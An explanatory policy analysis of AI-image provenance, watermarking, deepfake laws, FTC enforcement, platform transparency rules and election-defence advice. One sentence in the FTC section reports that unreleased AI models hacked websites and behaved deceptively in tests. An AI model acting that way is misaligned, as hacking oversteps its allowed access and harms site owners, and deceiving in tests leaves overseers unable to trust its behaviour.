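Cost could make provenance coverage uneven. Chandra says smaller media companies, for example in the Global South, may not be able to afford to build provenance into their products. The specification is free and open-source tools exist, but newsrooms still have to fit them into their work. NIST adds that news organisations often buy or reuse pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who may lack the equipment or a signing certificate. Chandra's smaller demand puts the first burden on AI developers and platforms, which are generally better able to pay, but it doesn't help a small newspaper whose genuine photographs have no provenance record,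 especially if readers come to distrust pictures without one.

On privacy, Chandra relies mostly on choice. People should opt in to provenance, and C2PA lets creators redact information that might endanger them. Chandra also recognises that a malicious tool could require users to add sensitive details. NIST adds that nobody can enforce C2PA's privacy recommendations on the companies that build the tools, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products could override them. A hidden watermark may increase the risk, because users may not know it is there and it is designed to last. The layers that preserve a provenance record can also make private information harder to remove.

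Making the standard voluntary protects people even less from repressive governments, which can make it compulsory. Chandra warns that they could use provenance systems to force journalists to identify themselves and to enforce laws against free expression. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes the enforced suppression of speech. A valid record doesn't have to name the photographer, because a camera or program can sign it in its own name, but the location and time could still identify that person. Chandra accepts that such fears may make media organisations in nondemocratic countries reluctant to adopt provenance.

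### A smaller role for transparency

The March paper had already said that content authenticity was no "silver bullet", so Chandra's essay later that year is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. In March, Chandra compared provenance with detection and favoured provenance. In the essay, which refers to "one small part of the puzzle", Chandra groups the two as "content-based methods" and finds both insufficient. Chandra also turns to giving people more control over what they see online.

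Part of the reason is that Chandra doubts there is a clear line between synthetic and nonsynthetic content. Chandra expects users and platforms to find content hard to classify as more of it becomes hybrid. A phone may use AI to process a photograph before its owner sees it. NIST notes that a camera could sign such a picture without fully recording what its software did. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, and synthetic media to eventually overtake authentic media.

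This is a serious problem for a detector that has to classify a whole picture as real or fake. C2PA handles it better, at least in principle, because a manifest can list separate edits and mark the part of the picture each one affected. But few people will read a full editing history while scrolling, and a short label loses most of the detail. "Made with AI" could describe both a news photograph sharpened with AI and a fabricated image of a riot. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argues in Kasra's report that disclosures should convey the type, degree and impact of a change. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces guidance on communicating the extent of AI's involvement. Even if a record specifies that AI altered the sky in a photograph, viewers still have to judge whether that change matters.

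## What Chandra asks of platforms and governments

Provenance records help viewers only if platforms keep them, and when Chandra was writing in early 2024, American platforms had no general duty to do so. The main US effort was a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, including promises to work on watermarks and "robust provenance". Chandra sees some value in voluntary commitments, because companies may cooperate and share information more readily and can change their methods as the technology develops. But Chandra says the whole effort would be "a toothless endeavor" without common standards and some regulation of social media.

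Companies also have a practical reason to wait for each other. AI developers gain little by attaching records that platforms will strip, and platforms have little reason to build a display for records that few files carry. A law requiring both to act would end the wait, although it wouldn't cover people who run open models on their own machines.

Chandra assigns most of the work to institutions, though users still decide what to believe. In Chandra's view, AI developers should build in safety from the training data onwards and mark what their tools produce. Platforms should pass that information on to viewers and report on the harm they find. Government should set the standards and penalise companies that ignore them. The March paper contains four proposals based on these ideas.

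### Standards from NIST

Chandra first proposes that NIST lead the development of US standards on provenance and watermarking. NIST can't impose standards on companies, but it can build agreement on them and test whether they work. Chandra wants it to measure both the technical methods and how people react to provenance information on AI-generated and human-made pictures. Firms would then try out draft standards internally, in cooperation with NIST, in a regulatory sandbox, which financial regulators have used to gather evidence before writing rules. Once the standards were final, Congress would apply them to technology companies, especially the large AI developers that had already made commitments, and the government would adopt them for its own content. Chandra expects adoption to be easier for the government because it has no profit motive.

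Drafting a standard would be hard, as one of Chandra's examples shows. Chandra suggests that a standard might define a robust watermark as a tamper-evident digital signature that nobody can easily crop out or remove. But a tamper-evident signature should fail when somebody edits the file, while a robust watermark should survive the edit, so a standard would need separate tests for the two.

A more serious weakness of the sandbox is that only willing firms would take part, so NIST would learn little about forgers who try to remove a mark or developers who never add one. NIST could bring in outside attackers to help test whether marks can be removed, but that wouldn't help with developers who don't use them.

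The proposal lost its political backing early. Chandra had relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed NIST to develop guidance on synthetic content. NIST published its survey of methods in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security. The survey remains useful, but it isn't the enforceable standard that Chandra wanted.

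### A working group with industry and civil society

Chandra also asked the Commerce Department to set up a formal working group of government, companies and civil society organisations. Companies would explain which authenticity methods they were exploring, and the group would look for new risks and advise on rules. Chandra thought industry was leading the conversation largely on its own, through coalitions such as C2PA.

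The companies would know the most about the tools and have the most to lose from strict rules, so they could steer the working group towards whatever they already sell. Including civil society helps only if its representatives have the time and technical knowledge to object. The group also can't make anyone act on its advice.

In February 2024, NIST launched something similar, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to support the AI Safety Institute. One of its working groups dealt with synthetic content. The consortium gave the three sides a place to meet, but the executive order behind its work on synthetic content remained in force for less than a year after the launch.

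### Investigations and penalties

The third proposal concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. In November 2023 the agency authorized its staff for ten years to issue civil investigative demands about AI products. These are legally binding orders for documents or testimony. Chandra wanted the FTC to use these orders on image generators, particularly tools for making NCII, and to impose financial costs on businesses that profit from such images. The agency would also study deceptive uses of AI images, such as those in advertising, and share the results across government.

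This proposal has come closest to happening, mostly because of the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which covers both real and AI-generated NCII. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) explains that since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. That month the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools remove clothing from pictures of people, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

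The 12 companies are just the kind Chandra had in mind, but the accusation in the letters was that they had no process for removal requests, not that they made the tools. In principle, a company could add such a process and keep selling the software. The Justice Department has gone further against some publishers by seizing web domains that carried forged sexual images and videos, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

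Strict deadlines and large fines can encourage platforms to remove lawful images, because a platform usually risks much less by doing so than by wrongly leaving an image up. A critic quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, warned that platforms would have an incentive to take down "anything that comes down the complaint line", and said the FTC had little experience of regulating content moderation. Congress may extend the approach anyway. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill for reporting and removing AI deepfakes more generally, although a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns.

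The FTC is using the power that Chandra highlighted to question large AI companies, but there is little sign that election deepfakes are a target. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson said the purpose was to gather information about possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. They followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Later that month the agency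 demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

An FTC consultation in September 2026 is closer to Chandra's concern about deceptive advertising. Newsroom America reported that the agency was considering whether to update its rule on impersonating governments and businesses, because platforms' systems for optimising adverts may help scams spread.

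Consumer law is an awkward tool for elections. It deals mainly with unfair or deceptive business practices, and a propagandist who posts a fake ballot video may not be selling anything. Giving a politically led agency more power over speech is also risky. Chandra acknowledges that the FTC often gets politicised in Congress but still considers it well placed to act. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology site openly hostile to the agency's current leadership, reported that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a federal court called the agency's investigation of the group a First Amendment violation. The case did not involve AI images, but it shows why people might worry about how the agency would treat political content.

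### What platforms would have to report

Chandra's last proposal is a transparency law for social media, modelled partly on the EU's Digital Services Act. Very large platforms would publish a report twice a year covering:

- how many harmful AI-generated images spread on the platform
- how much of this content the platform took down
- trends in each type of harm, such as disinformation or sexual content
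- how many users engaged with confirmed AI-generated misinformation or disinformation
- how much AI-generated content was political disinformation
- where the harms originated geographically

Large platforms already publish their own reports, but Chandra points out that there is no uniform standard for what the reports include. Common categories would let the public see how big the problem is, and Chandra hopes they would also encourage platforms to build stronger safety teams.

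Platforms probably could not fill in all these figures reliably. The hypothetical detector described earlier, with its 95 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate, flagged 590 of 10,000 images when only 100 were fake. A platform that counted every flagged image as fake would overstate the number of fakes almost sixfold.

If the platform knew its detector's error rates, it could correct the figure:

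estimated share of fakes = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 1 percent, which is right. But if the platform believed the false-alarm rate was 4 percent, it would estimate (5.9 − 4) / (95 − 4), or about 2.1 percent, about twice the true figure. Error rates change with compression and with each new generator, so a platform could easily be wrong by one percentage point, and an apparent rise in fakes might only reflect a change in the detector's error rates.

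Even a perfect detector would only identify synthetic images. To count disinformation, someone would still have to judge whether each image was false and whether the person who posted it meant to deceive. Chandra avoids part of this problem by asking about engagement with "confirmed" cases. But that figure depends on how thoroughly a platform investigates, so a company with a large investigative team could appear to have a worse problem than one that hardly checks. Trained reviewers could produce a better estimate from a random sample of posts, though they would still disagree about political claims. Platforms can more easily count the images they remove, because they make those decisions themselves.

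The second part of the law would require platforms, working with large AI developers, to give users easy access to provenance or watermark information on AI-generated images. Chandra considers this especially important for political and sexual images. Companies would decide how to build this access into their products, and NIST's standards would define what counted. Chandra prefers opt-in provenance, which is hard to combine with a duty to disclose AI images because anyone who wants to deceive won't opt in. Lawmakers could make provenance records compulsory for AI generators and optional for cameras, but Chandra doesn't say so explicitly.

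Chandra also endorsed two bills. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would make large platforms give data to outside researchers whose proposals the National Science Foundation had approved, so that people outside the platforms could check their figures. A company that refused could face FTC action and lose some of its legal protection for what users post. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would require large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, among other things. Chandra cites the February 2022 version of that bill, which lapsed with that Congress in January 2023, over a year before the paper appeared. The 2023 version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act lapsed in January 2025.

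### How far the law allows such rules

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Chandra says platforms therefore can't be held legally accountable for that content, which is slightly too broad because the law has exceptions, including one for federal crimes. Chandra did not expect effective reform of Section 230 soon and looked for measures that could work without reform. Reports and labels are a sensible choice because they concern what the platform itself does.

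The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle, particularly for the reports. A similar California law, passed in 2022, required large platforms to report twice a year on how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. Requiring platforms to count "political disinformation" would invite the same challenge. A requirement to disclose that software generated a picture is probably more likely to survive one, because courts are more willing to let governments require factual disclosures from businesses.

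State laws on deepfakes have met both obstacles. According to *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, almost every state has criminal laws on deepfakes. More than half had also passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns by the end of 2025. In 2024 California passed one law banning the distribution of certain deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. A federal judge struck down both in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025, finding that the first violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode the second.

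California has since passed a narrower law that is very close to Chandra's disclosure proposal. Passed in October 2025 with a start date of January 2027, it requires large platforms to let users inspect the provenance data that arrives with a file and bars them from knowingly stripping it. Because the law doesn't require anyone to decide whether a picture is true, it should be easier to defend in court than the election laws.

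The EU's main labelling duties, set out in the AI Act of 2024, fall on the companies that provide AI systems and the people who use them. Providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, though the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. These duties don't by themselves require platforms to keep a mark when somebody uploads a file, a gap that California's law tries to close.

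### Advice for election officials

Unlike the policy survey by Helmus and Chandra, the election paper by Posard and colleagues makes specific recommendations. These are for the federal officials who protect election infrastructure, and none of the recommendations depends on identifying every fake.

The authors first want federal agencies to warn the public about influence operations through trusted nonpartisan partners, such as cybersecurity experts. These partners would use the same social media platforms as the propagandists to explain how a campaign works and how it uses AI. The authors also want state and local officials involved, so that the party in power can't easily exploit the warnings. They add that agencies must weigh any intervention against users' and platforms' First Amendment rights. They cite a 2020 case in which US intelligence agencies revealed that Iranian hackers had posed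 as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and sent threatening emails to Democratic voters.

Posard and colleagues think that public awareness, combined with consistent messages from all levels of government, could be the most important defence. Their own evidence gives some reason to doubt this, because news outlets and social media users paid little attention when RAND researchers exposed suspicious Twitter accounts in October 2020.

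Chandra and co-authors also ask for more support for local election offices, which may have to deal with hacking, disinformation and death threats against staff. They name two sources of help, an information-sharing centre for election offices and a federal programme for joint cyber defence. The federal government stopped funding the information-sharing centre in early 2025, so local offices lost some of the support the authors wanted to strengthen.

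Their third recommendation is for officials to rehearse emergencies using scenarios that reflect local risks, with safeguards to keep the exercises transparent and prevent them from helping any candidate. An exercise based on the false flyers, for example, could establish in advance who would announce the correct election date and through which channels. Rehearsing emergencies is probably the most practical of the three ideas, because a county can do it without a new law or a reliable detector.

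### Giving people more control

In an essay in Kasra's report, Chandra argues that the long-term strategy should be to strengthen human agency, meaning people's control over the information they consume and their part in public life online. Chandra wants people to have more say over how companies use their data and what appears in their feeds, and to be able to fund collective efforts to improve online information. Chandra says the essay's three examples all need more research and development.

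Community Notes began as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The software estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's usual viewpoint and publishes a note only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to take over the system, but gathering enough ratings takes time. Chandra concedes that Community Notes is too slow to stop misinformation from going viral.

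Research supports that concession. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing Community Notes had not measurably reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes came too late. A 2025 study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that once a post received a note, it got an average of 46 percent fewer reposts and 44 percent fewer likes than the researchers would have expected without one. Both results can be true because a note can sharply slow a post's spread after most people have already seen it. For a false claim on election day, that delay could matter more than the note's eventual effect.

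Polis, which Taiwan has used to make policy, helps large groups find points of agreement. People submit short statements and vote on each other's, but they can't reply directly, which removes much of the reward for provoking a fight. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support across groups. Polis could give the public a better way to discuss rules for AI in elections, but it isn't designed to check whether a video is real.

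Chandra's third example is a digital credential that lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check each person once. Cryptography would then let that person prove to websites that they hold a valid credential, without letting the sites link their accounts. If each person could get only one credential, a small team would find it much harder to run thousands of accounts posing as voters. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and an issuer could refuse them to people it dislikes. The credentials also wouldn't stop a campaign from posting a deepfake under its own name, as several did in 2026.
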